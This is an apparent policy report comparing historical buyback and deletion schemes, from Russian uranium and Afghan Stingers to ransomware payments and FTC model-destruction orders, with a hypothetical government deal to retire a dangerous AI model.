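
The deal gave nobody a reason to produce weapon-grade uranium for sale. Making a new kilogram takes 193 units of enrichment work and making the uranium to dilute it takes another 133, but making the same fuel directly takes only 183. Russia also appears to have stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons after 1988, before the United States started buying its stockpile.

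### When the other side calls it reversible

In a separate agreement in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of their own weapon-grade plutonium domestically. This was more a mutual promise than a purchase, although the United States also offered Russia money towards its share. Under a revision that took effect in 2011, both countries would turn the plutonium into reactor fuel and burn it.

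The American fuel plant, in South Carolina, ran far over budget. By 2016 the Obama administration wanted to mix the plutonium with other substances and bury it in a salt formation in New Mexico instead. President Putin objected that plutonium treated this way could go back into weapons. He suspended the agreement in October 2016, and Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

The objection had a sound technical basis. Diluting warhead uranium mixes two isotopes of one element, while the American method mixes plutonium with other substances that can be removed chemically. The American method also leaves the plutonium weapon-grade, whereas burning it in a reactor changes the mix of isotopes and leaves the remainder inside intensely radioactive spent fuel. Digging the plutonium out of a deep repository would be slow and hard to hide, but the repository would be on American soil and under American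 control. The uranium deal avoided this problem because the buyer took the material away.

Russia had other complaints besides reversibility. It suspended the agreement two years after annexing Crimea, and its conditions for resuming included an end to American sanctions and a smaller military presence in eastern NATO countries. The change of method may have been a pretext, but it gave Russia a technical reason to say that the United States had broken the agreement. A government that pays a rival state to convert an AI model could face a similar dispute if the two sides haven't agreed in advance on how to test whether the conversion can be reversed.

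### A whole stock in one purchase

The United States made a much quicker purchase in Kazakhstan in 1994, under the name Project Sapphire. A metal plant there held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from the Soviet period. An American team spent several weeks packing it, and that November it was flown to Delaware and trucked to Tennessee. The price is usually estimated at around $25 million in cash and aid. At 25 kilograms per warhead, that is roughly $1 million per warhead's worth of uranium, close to what Russia received.

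The team could weigh what it found and take all of it, so the deal needed no inspectors afterwards. Kazakhstan had decided not to keep nuclear weapons and could not replace the uranium because it had no enrichment plant. But the purchase covered material at only one site. Kazakhstan had other nuclear material, including spent fuel from a reactor at Aktau, and securing it took many more years.

### Buying back the Stingers

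In Afghanistan, the CIA tried to buy weapons from many sellers who had other customers. During the 1980s, the United States had given Afghan rebels roughly 1,000 Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans" (1993) reports that the rebels may have used up to 250 of them against Soviet forces. After the war, American officials feared that terrorists would use the rest against airliners.

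The CIA first offered humanitarian supplies and reconstruction materials, which the Afghans turned down. It then got $10 million to buy the Stinger missiles, and in July 1993 it asked for another $55 million because other buyers kept outbidding it. A Stinger that had originally cost $25,000 to $30,000 was selling for more than $100,000. At that price, the $55 million, which was more than all 1,000 missiles had originally cost, would have bought at most 550.

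Some militia commanders didn't want to sell, because the missiles were a status symbol and useful in a civil war. Iran had probably obtained some of the missiles. Several other countries were making similar ones, so even a complete buyback would have left terrorists with alternatives.

The American money probably helped raise the price, since it added a rich buyer to a market with a fixed supply. Dawn's *26 Stingers retrieved, 200 still missing* gives a price of $65,000 for the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and $120,000 for a second round of purchases after September 2001. But other buyers were bidding too, and black-market reports can't show how much of the increase the CIA caused. Afghan sellers couldn't make more Stingers, but the high price gave them a reason to keep the ones they had and wait for a better offer.

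The share of the missiles that the CIA recovered is unclear. Rare Historical Photos, a weak source, claims that the CIA collected most of them but that about 600 were still missing in 1996. Both claims can't be true if only about 750 were left after the war. After 2001, a source involved in the deals told Dawn that the Americans had recovered 26 and that more than 200 were still missing. An analyst interviewed by RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, doubted that even the CIA knew how many still worked, because their batteries had degraded.

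That decay helped the buyer, since a missile it failed to find would eventually stop working. A model file doesn't wear out, because its holder can keep copying it to new disks.

### Why some sellers accepted

Needing money doesn't by itself explain why a holder agrees to sell. Russia needed money, but it also had more weapon-grade uranium than its shrinking arsenal required, and it kept a deterrent. The sale barely reduced its security, because its remaining 700 tonnes were enough for some 28,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. Kazakhstan kept no deterrent, but it had already decided to do without one. The Afghan commanders also needed money, yet many held out because the missiles were still useful to them and other buyers were offering more.

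Russia's later refusal to extend the uranium deal supports this explanation. American politicians and analysts wanted the deal to continue after 2013, but a spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, asked, "Why should we do even more?" Russia had less to gain by then, because its government was much richer and a 2008 agreement would let it sell ordinary reactor fuel directly to American power companies. Pavlov and Rybachenkov add that Rosatom wanted the remaining surplus for Russia's own nuclear industry.

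These cases can show that such purchases are possible and how they worked, but not how often they would succeed. There are only a few, all with the same buyer, and people who took part in the uranium deal wrote much of its history. The cases also provide little evidence about additionality, meaning whether the purchases achieved anything that would not have happened anyway. Russia might have diluted some of the uranium later for its own power stations, and nobody knows whether thieves would have stolen any of it in the meantime.

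### Whether the comparison misleads

Some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and even tight export controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling of advanced chips. Its strategic value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old bomb transforms a country's strategic position.

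Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, but that no comparable line separates peaceful from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They also point out that AI development is spread across many companies. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

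These objections are strong against a plan to copy nuclear policy wholesale. The reply is that the nuclear cases still help to identify which physical properties made a purchase work, and so which ones an AI scheme would have to replace:

| | Weapon-grade uranium | Stinger missiles | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the seller hand it over and still have it? | No | No | Yes, by keeping a copy |
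| What does buying half achieve? | Half as much is left to use or steal | Fewer missiles are left, perhaps at a higher price | Little, if the other half are copies of the same model |
| Who can make more? | States with enrichment plants | Arms makers in several countries | Anyone with a copy |
| What happens if it sits in storage? | It stays usable | Its batteries degrade | It stays usable if the holder maintains the file |

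The critics' point about gradual value also helps explain why Russia sold. If a smaller arsenal deters almost as well as a larger one, a state loses very little by selling the surplus. But an AI developer that gives up its best model loses its lead, and Klyman and Piliero note that the advantages of AI don't plateau. A developer with an old model it no longer needs is closer to Russia's position in 1993.

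Klyman and Piliero grant one important similarity between the technologies, that both depend on finite physical inputs, which for AI are advanced chips. An inspector can count chips, and a seller who ships them abroad no longer has them, so in these respects they resemble uranium much more than model weights do. But buying chips would not remove an existing model. The closest nuclear equivalent of a model file is a digital bomb design, which a seller can also hand over while keeping a copy.

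## Field trials and statistical studies of buyback programmes

Researchers can't tell from the nuclear purchases what the sellers would have done without the money. With more ordinary programmes they sometimes can, because many people get the same offer and they can compare them with similar people who don't. The best evidence comes from Uganda, where a charity paid forest owners to leave their trees standing.

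### Trees that would have stood anyway

Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, reported a randomised trial in 121 villages in western Uganda. A public lottery put 60 villages in the programme and left the other 61 for comparison. In the programme villages, a charity offered forest owners $28 a year for each hectare they didn't clear. The average owner had two hectares and could earn $56 a year, about 5 percent of average household income. An owner could get $20 to $40 for the timber from one large tree, according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*. Owners who joined had to enrol all their primary forest. Monitors made spot checks, and the charity paid at the end of each year.

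After about a year and a half, satellite images showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 percent in the paid villages and by 9.1 percent in the others. Only 32 percent of the owners had signed up, and 88 percent of those kept to the contract, but the programme still roughly halved the loss. The reduction may have exceeded the share of owners enrolled because those owners had been cutting more trees than average, or because their neighbours started cutting less too, but the difference could also be due to chance.

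The result depended heavily on who signed up. Jayachandran and colleagues used the unpaid villages to predict how much forest each owner would have cut without the programme. Owners predicted to cut little were no more likely to enrol than the rest. If the 32 percent who enrolled had been the owners least likely to cut, the programme would have paid them for keeping to their contracts without saving any forest.

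This even mix of owners was partly luck. About three quarters of those who stayed out hadn't heard of the programme, didn't know what it was about or had trouble enrolling. Some feared it was a trick to take their land, and others preferred to cut down their trees. An AI company would hear about a government's offer, and its lawyers would work out whether it would lose anything by accepting. A scheme for AI is therefore likely to attract more sellers who were going to give up the capability anyway.

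A later trial in Mexico tested what happens when owners can choose which land to enrol, as they can in the country's national scheme. Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra (2024), in *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness*, give the example of a woman who has 20 hectares of forest and wants to clear 4. She enrols the other 16, clears the 4 as planned and collects full payment for the 16.

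The trial involved 64 landowners who had recently applied to the national scheme. Some were randomly offered a contract for the parcels named in their application, and the rest were offered one for all their forest. The applications had left out about half of the owners' forest. In the previous year, the owners had cleared less than 1 percent of the land they put forward and 23 percent of the land they left out.

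The contract covering all of an owner's forest reduced annual clearing by 41 percent compared with the ordinary contract, from about 14 percent of the forest to about 8 percent, although fewer owners complied. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues calculate that it saved more than four times as much forest for the same money. That figure relies on an earlier estimate of what the ordinary contract achieves, because the trial had no unpaid group. The trial was also small, and owners with the ordinary contract had already been clearing their left-out land faster before it began, which may have made the new contract look better than it was.

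If Heron's company could choose which models to enter in the buyback, it would likewise offer the government last year's model and keep Heron.

### Cutting elsewhere, and cutting later

The Ugandan owners could have taken the money and cut trees elsewhere. Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover across whole villages, so their figures include any cutting that moved to a neighbour's land. They also checked for cutting outside the villages. If owners had been taking trees from government reserves, the programme should have looked more effective in villages near a reserve, but it didn't. Unpaid villages close to paid ones lost no more trees than those further away, and timber dealers visited unpaid villages no more often than paid ones.

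These checks could still have missed extra cutting in the rest of Uganda, because the region sells timber and charcoal to a national market. A programme in 60 villages would barely affect that market, but a nationwide programme might.

When the payments stopped, the cutting resumed. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) followed the same villages until December 2016:

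| Loss of tree cover | Paid villages | Unpaid villages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per year during the programme | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Per year afterwards | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| In total, 2011 to 2016 | 37.4% | 46.6% |

The paid villages didn't catch up on the cutting they had put off, so in 2016 they still had more forest than they would have had without the payments. Kemigisha, Babweteera and colleagues (2023), in *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, studied 268 people, some of whom had taken part in the same programme. They found no remaining effect on the rate of cutting four years after the programme ended, but the extra forest from the paid years was still there.

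The payments worked like a lease, but some of the benefit outlasted them because clearing a forest takes time. A company paid to keep Heron out of use could put it back into service the day the payments stop. The Ugandan trial's calculations included a similar case, in which owners immediately cut all the trees they had put off cutting. The benefits were then 0.8 times the cost, compared with 14.8 times if owners returned to their normal rate of cutting. Leasing an AI capability would be much closer to the case of immediate cutting, unless the buyer used the time well, for example by repairing the security holes that Heron can find.

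### Guns, with and without a ban on buying another

In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia then banned several types of firearm and required their owners to sell them to the government. The government collected about 640,000 guns, commonly estimated to be around a fifth of the guns in the country.

Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before the 1996 National Firearms Agreement, and researchers still disagree about whether it made them fall faster. Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the evidence in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* and found the best support for a reduction in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, found an effect only on gun suicides.

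Lee and Suardi, in *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, searched the death records for a change in trend without assuming when it happened, and found no large effect on gun homicides or suicides. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) compared gun deaths with deaths by other means. It found no clear extra fall in gun suicides among women, and an upward shift in the trend among men. Duenow and Connelly (2023), in *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides*, describe the effect on gun deaths as largely unresolved.

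The ban, stricter licensing and the payments took effect together, so even a clear fall in deaths wouldn't show how much the payments contributed. They may have mattered mainly because they made the ban easier for owners to accept.

American gun buybacks are voluntary, and cities or counties usually run them. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) compared crime before and after buybacks with crime in places that hadn't held one, and found no evidence that buybacks reduced gun crime. The published version ruled out a fall of more than 1.2 percent in the following year and found no effect on gun suicides or homicides. A summary with the same title for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives three likely reasons: cities pay too little, most sellers are unlikely to commit crimes, and the guns they bring are older and work less well than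 average.

The main weakness of this evidence is that American buybacks collect very few of a community's guns. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warns that studies could therefore miss real effects. If a city bought 1,000 of its residents' 100,000 guns, and those guns were as likely as any others to be used in a crime, gun crime would fall by 1 percent, a drop that Ferrazares and colleagues can't rule out. Their results show that the usual American buyback achieves little, but they don't show that buying a fifth of a city's guns would also achieve little.

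An American seller can also buy another gun the next day. Someone who gets $100 for a broken revolver can put the money toward a working $300 pistol, so the city may have helped pay for a better weapon. A ban on buying replacements prevents this. In Australia, an owner who sold a banned rifle couldn't legally replace it with the same kind.

The owner could still buy a permitted gun. Australia had a record 4.1 million firearms in 2025, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). The prime minister said this was more than at the time of the Port Arthur buyback. The population has grown by about half since then, so the number of guns per person may not have risen. But the ban on certain types didn't stop people from buying others.

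In December 2025, an attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach killed 15 people. The attackers had obtained their guns legally, including a straight-pull rifle, which reloads faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle. New South Wales has since put such rifles in a more restricted category and limited most owners to four guns. It is paying up to A$1,000 for each gun above the limit, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). The buyback started on 2 November 2026 (The Point, *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback*, 2026), so it is too early to measure its effect.

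A limit on the total closes a gap that the 1996 ban left open. A contract that forbids Heron's company to rebuild Heron would have the same gap, because the company could train a different model with the same skill. The contract would have to forbid the company to train any model with that skill.

### Waste gas and coca planted for the payment

Field evidence also supports the theory that people will produce something harmful if they expect someone to pay for its removal. Some chemical factories create HFC-23 as a waste gas. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* explains that the gas warms the planet about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a UN climate treaty, a factory could destroy the gas and earn one carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that would have caused the same warming.

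The payments were far too high. In a related UN scheme for developing countries, factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit and sell the credits for more than €24 when prices peaked in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Destroying one tonne of the gas therefore cost under €12,000 and could bring in about €288,000.

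Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another very potent greenhouse gas. All of them produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once destroying more of it could earn more credits. At two plants, output of the main product didn't rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so higher production alone doesn't explain the extra waste there.

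There were only three projects, and Schneider and Kollmuss had no comparison group. According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said they couldn't prove fraud, and a Russian specialist rejected their findings. But evidence from the scheme for developing countries gives the findings some independent support. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories in that scheme produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

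The evidence on that scheme is less damning overall. Another study, as described by Carbon Pulse, found that some factories had increased production during the years that set their baseline and later received too many credits. Other projects received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. The factories' behaviour is still a warning for an AI buyer, because developers who know which period will determine what they can sell have a reason to build more during it.

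Colombia made a similar mistake with coca, the source of cocaine. In May 2014, during peace talks, the government and the FARC guerrillas announced that coca farmers who voluntarily switched to other crops would receive material help. They didn't reach a final agreement until 2016, so people had about two years to plant coca and qualify.

Prem, Vargas and Mejía (2023), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, compared areas that were more or less suitable for growing coca, before and after the announcement. They conclude that the announcement caused an unprecedented increase in cocaine production and offset almost 20 years of American-backed efforts to reduce it. This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after one because it removes the effect of any change that affected all of Colombia equally. But some changes would have had more effect where coca grows well. For example, Colombia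 stopped spraying coca fields from the air in 2015, which could explain part of the later growth.

In both cases, producing more to collect the payments was unusually easy. A factory that already makes the gas can make more at little cost, and planting coca costs a farmer far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a frontier model. Few companies could spend that much just to sell a model to a government, although keeping an old one costs very little.

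### What Germany paid for closing coal plants

Germany used auctions to find out how little it could pay coal plant owners to stop burning coal. Each owner named a price, and winning bidders received what they had asked for. The regulator held seven rounds for about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity, and over 40 plants will have stopped burning coal as a result, according to Clean Energy Wire.

In the first round, in 2020, the German government agreed to pay €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of coal capacity, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender* (2020). That is about €66,000 per megawatt. In the third round, the regulator wanted 2,481 megawatts but received bids for only 2,133. It accepted all of them, the first time that even the highest bidders had won. Prices ranged from zero to €155,000 per megawatt and averaged almost €103,000,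 according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). The plants differed between rounds, but a lack of competition probably explains part of the higher price, since an owner who expects every bid to succeed has no reason to ask for less than the maximum.

Germany's coal phase-out law lowered the maximum price over time, so owners who waited risked getting less. In the last round, successful bids ranged from €45,000 to €85,200 per megawatt, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). After that round, the regulator would order plants to stop burning coal, starting with the oldest, and pay their owners nothing. The CIA's Stinger programme instead rewarded sellers who held out, because its prices kept rising.

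Even so, the last round attracted bids for only about 280 of the 542 megawatts on offer, all from plants smaller than 150 megawatts. Some of the remaining owners may have expected to earn more by running their plants until they were ordered to close. The threat of closure without compensation pressures an owner only if closure is near enough to reduce the plant's value.

These auctions may have paid owners to close plants that were due to close anyway. The third round included a bid of zero, so at least one owner didn't need any money to stop, and the regulator noted that other plants were closing or switching fuel outside the auctions. But neither fact shows how many of the paid plants would have stopped by the same date without the money. Unlike in Uganda, no lottery decided who received an offer, so researchers can't simply compare paid plants with similar plants that received no offer.

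### Companies that buy in order to shelve

Companies, like governments, sometimes buy a product to get rid of it. A drug company may buy a smaller firm and stop work on its new drug because that drug would compete with one the buyer already sells. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Cunningham, Ederer and Ma try to measure how often this happens.

Companies rarely admit to buying a drug project to protect their existing drugs, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at what happened to the projects after they were bought. They compared projects bought by a company with an overlapping product to projects bought by a company without one. If buyers did not have this motive, both groups should have continued at similar rates, other things being equal. The development rate was 23.4 percent lower for the overlapping projects.

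"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of all acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry, or about 50 a year, are made to shut down a potential competitor's project. The lower figure can be reproduced by assuming that a killer acquisition always ends the project and that every other project continues at the normal rate. Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products were developed at a rate 23.4 percent below normal, so under these assumptions 23.4 percent of overlapping acquisitions were killer acquisitions. If about 22.7 percent of all acquisitions overlapped, killer acquisitions made up 0.234 × 0.227 = 5.3 percent of the total.

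The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of projects were otherwise similar. A company that already sells a drug for a disease may be quicker to see that a rival drug is weak, and may drop it for that reason rather than to protect its own sales. Cunningham and colleagues considered several such explanations and rejected them. The gap appeared mainly in markets with little present or future competition, where a company has the most profit to protect, which supports their conclusion.

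That pattern also suggests that companies spending their own money recognise how little they protect by shelving one drug when several rivals are developing similar ones. A government should be equally reluctant to buy one dangerous AI model if several others have the same capabilities.

Drug companies have an advantage over a government that buys model weights. They can acquire a whole firm, including its patents, and a patent can stop others from copying a drug even after its formula is public. AI companies could also buy and shelve each other's models, but someone could still steal a shelved model, and competition authorities might object to the purchase. Economists Incorporated notes in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that regulators already examine such deals more closely in drugs and technology.

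### Which findings carry over to AI

The findings about how sellers behave should carry over best to AI, because they depend more on the offer than on the product. Like a Mexican landowner, an AI company has reason to hand over what it doesn't need, and like a Russian factory, it has reason to produce more of what earns a payment. Some of these problems would probably be worse in AI, where sellers are few and well informed.

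The size of the benefits in Uganda can't be used to predict the benefits of paying companies to retire dangerous AI models. Each hectare that a Ugandan owner left alone stayed forest even if other owners kept cutting, but a few companies that keep a dangerous model can supply everyone who wants to use it.

The buyers in these programmes could also check what they were paying for. Police can count guns, and a regulator can check whether a power station is burning coal. The Ugandan charity could refuse to pay an owner whose trees were missing, and the researchers could use satellites to look for cutting on land that no contract covered. Nobody can count hidden copies of a model's weights in the same way, so researchers would also struggle to measure what a deal had achieved.

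Counting what the seller destroys would not be enough. Operators of the Russian projects could measure the gas they burned, but the problem was how much of it they had produced in order to burn it. To detect the same problem in AI, a buyer would need to know which models a company would have trained or kept without the scheme.

A randomised trial of paying companies to retire or convert dangerous AI capabilities is hardly possible. Researchers in Uganda could divide 121 villages into two groups, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they watch each other so closely that an offer to one would change what the others did.

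A government could instead measure harm, as the gun studies do, by counting computer break-ins before and after it buys Heron. But other models, better defences and changes in what victims report would also affect the count. Researchers still disagree about the effect of Australia's gun buyback almost 30 years later, even though it removed about 640,000 guns at once and the country keeps good records of deaths.

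## Cases of digital material deleted for money or by order

Companies that pay criminals to delete stolen files can't see whether the files are actually deleted. An AI company would probably behave better than a criminal gang, but anyone paying it to delete something would have the same problem.

### Ransoms for stolen files

Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. Many now also steal a copy and charge for not publishing it, and some skip the encryption. SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026) describes a small county government that paid Kairos in June 2025 not to publish 2 terabytes of files, about the size of the weights of the largest open AI models. Nobody has linked Kairos to any encryption software.

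The most direct evidence of what such buyers get comes from LockBit, a gang with thousands of victims. British police and the FBI took over its servers in February 2024. Some of the data there belonged to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*. The gang did not routinely delete stolen data after payment, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The gang also kept some paying victims' data on file-sharing sites, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down*, so wiping its own servers would not have removed every copy.

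Many lawyers and security advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its promises. Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortionists, writes in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that this advice looked reasonable for a long time. Gangs rarely published the data of victims who had paid, and nobody could see what was still on the servers.

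In the Change Healthcare case, the gang that took the ransom didn't control all the copies of the stolen data. Change Healthcare processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in 2024 to the leaders of a gang called ALPHV, and UnitedHealth's chief executive confirmed the payment to the Senate. Such gangs supply the software and leave the break-ins to partners, called affiliates, who get a share of each ransom. Someone claiming to be the affiliate behind this break-in complained online that ALPHV had kept all the money and that he still had the data. ALPHV posted a fake police notice and vanished. Weeks later, a group called RansomHub demanded a second ransom and published samples of the files.

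In December 2024, a hacker stole the records of more than 60 million students and nine million teachers from PowerSchool, which makes software for schools. PowerSchool paid, and the hacker sent a video that appeared to show the data being deleted, according to The Record. Five months later, someone demanded money from four of PowerSchool's school district customers. It was unclear whether this was the original group, according to CyberScoop's *PowerSchool customers hit by downstream extortion threats*, but PowerSchool said that data samples from the new threats matched the stolen data.

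Global News reports that PowerSchool confirmed Matthew Lane, a college student, was behind the breach. Lane had earlier tried to extort $200,000 from a telecommunications company. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025) says that when the company doubted that paying would end the threat, he replied, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." He gave no proof. SecurityWeek reports that a court later ordered Lane to pay $14 million in restitution, but he had returned only about $160,000, and most of the roughly $3 million ransom was still missing. So a buyer may not get its money back even if the police catch the seller.

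A seller can also lose control of the files before it deletes them. A group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026 and said it was taking steps to delete them. Another group then posted data that seemed to come from the same theft and demanded its own ransom. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that someone had apparently broken into Icarus's systems, although it is not fully clear what happened.

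Sellers have started to supply records as evidence of deletion. In May 2026 Instructure, the owner of the teaching platform Canvas, reached an agreement with hackers who said they had stolen about 6.65 terabytes of data. The company said that the hackers had returned the data and sent "shred logs", or records of file erasure, according to DW. But a log covers only the copies that the program was set to erase, and a dishonest seller can fabricate one. Instructure admitted that it couldn't be sure the data was gone and didn't say whether it had paid, according to OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen from the Canvas educational platform* (2026).

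Getting stolen data back gives even less assurance, since the thieves may still have a copy. RUAG, an arms company owned by the Swiss state, paid a gang that had stolen data from its American subsidiary, and its chairman said that it "got all the data back", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss defence firm RUAG paid ransom to hackers*.

### What the success rates measure

Joe Hoosech, who works for a cyber insurer, estimates that 75 to 80 percent of organisations that pay a ransom get their data decrypted and not leaked, according to IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?*. For a 2026 report, the security company Proofpoint surveyed almost 1,000 specialists and found that 54 percent of organisations had met the attackers' demands and that more than 37 percent of victims faced another demand almost immediately after the first payment, according to *Чи варто платити хакерам викуп*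 from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua.

Neither source measured whether data was deleted. Hoosech's estimate counts it as a success if a gang keeps a copy and does nothing with it. By that measure, LockBit victims who paid and never saw their data published would also have been successes, until police found the data on the gang's servers. Proofpoint's figure includes victims who paid mainly to unlock their systems, and a second demand may have been for the rest of the decryption key.

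The samples are also biased, and in more than one direction:

- Security advisers see only victims who hire them. They may advise against paying in the worst cases, which would make the outcomes of those who do pay look better.
- They may also stop following a case once the negotiation ends. PowerSchool's customers didn't hear from the extortionists for five months.
- Journalists hear about second demands more often than about payments after which nothing happened, so news reports exaggerate failures.

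Veeam, which owns Coveware, says its figures come from its own casework and are not a representative sample. In those cases, 19 percent of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026, far below Proofpoint's 54 percent. Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* warns that figures from security advisers and surveys come from different populations and can't be compared directly. None of these figures shows what share of sellers really deleted the files. The LockBit raid doesn't show this either, because the police didn't say how many of the paying victims' files they found.

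Buyers seem to be losing confidence. Coveware's payment rate was 28 percent at the start of 2024, and it has now fallen to 15 percent among victims whose files were stolen but not encrypted. The drop is larger across mass thefts, in which a gang exploits one product to rob many of its users. Roughly 20 percent of victims paid after the GoAnywhere theft, less than 2.5 percent after MOVEit, and almost none after two later ones, according to Coveware figures reported by SecurityWeek.

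The victims of the last of these thefts, users of Oracle's business software in 2025, had good reason to be afraid, because their data was often sensitive and most couldn't work out what the gang had taken. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that such conditions would have led many victims to pay in 2021. The decline in payment since then is roughly what the earlier calculation with honest companies and cheats predicts, since buyers stop paying when they think too few sellers are honest. Distrust may not be the only reason, as payment also doesn't free a victim from its legal duties after a breach.

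### What a seller's reputation can secure

A gang that cheats one victim may lose money from the next. Reputation can therefore replace proof if:

chance of being caught × future income lost > gain from cheating

Suppose a gang expects $50 million in future ransoms, which depend on victims trusting it, and could make $2 million by secretly selling a paying victim's data. If it published the data, victims would almost certainly find out, so it would risk about $50 million for $2 million. If it sold a copy privately with a 1 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss would be only $500,000. The gang would therefore keep its promise not to publish the data, but would sell a copy despite having promised to delete it.

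This explains why gangs' decryption keys often work. A victim can test a key immediately, as Veeam points out, and tell others if it fails. Victims can also see whether their data appears online or the gang asks for more money. The seller's need for a good reputation can secure these parts of a deal fairly well, as long as the seller expects to stay in business. ALPHV's leaders didn't expect to stay in business, so they took the $22 million and closed.

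Sellers can also fake the behaviour that builds a reputation. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit apologised, handed over the decryption key for free and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed and built another 127 attacks.

Even an honest seller can't guarantee the deletion of copies it doesn't know about. Icarus may have planned to delete Klue's data, but that wouldn't have removed copies that other criminals had taken. An AI company could likewise try to delete every copy of Heron but miss a backup, or a copy that a departing employee took home.

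An AI company still has much more reason than a gang to keep such an agreement. Suppose Heron's company expects to earn $1 billion from future government contracts and would lose them all if it broke the agreement. If a secret copy is worth $20 million to the company, cheating is a bad bet when the chance of being caught is above 2 percent. Employees who might report the copy could easily raise the chance above that. But if the copy is worth $500 million because it lets the company catch up with a rival, the chance has to be above 50 percent. A military programme may have no public reputation to lose.

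### Models destroyed by government order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has several times ordered companies to destroy AI models without paying them. The first order, in 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data under false pretences. The company had to destroy the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that deleting the data alone isn't enough because a model keeps working after its training data is gone.

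The main later cases had similar terms:

| Company | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition, and kept photos after users closed their accounts | The photos from closed accounts, face data used without consent, and models built with either |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The improperly collected data and models built with it |
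| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition in its shops, which wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | The images from the system, and data and models derived from them |

The companies certified the destruction themselves, in sworn statements to the FTC. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that had received the material to delete it. The FTC can demand more documents, and a company that lies risks prosecution and large fines. But the orders didn't assign inspectors to search the companies' servers for leftover models, and the FTC doesn't appear to have reported any such search. Rite Aid had to hire an outside assessor for its data security, which is a different task from looking for a hidden copy.

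Facebook's earlier experience with Cambridge Analytica shows that written assurances of deletion can be unreliable. Facebook learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed user data to the consultancy, and it obtained written certifications that everyone involved had deleted the data. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. However, the certifications were private letters, and lying in them carried less risk than lying in a sworn statement to a regulator.

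The Everalbum order also shows how little a company may lose from such a deletion. By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and sold face recognition to businesses. It said it had already released a new model in September 2020 that did not use the app users' data. The order removed the model built with that data but left the company with its face recognition capability. That was reasonable in a privacy case, but it would be a failure if the capability itself were the danger.

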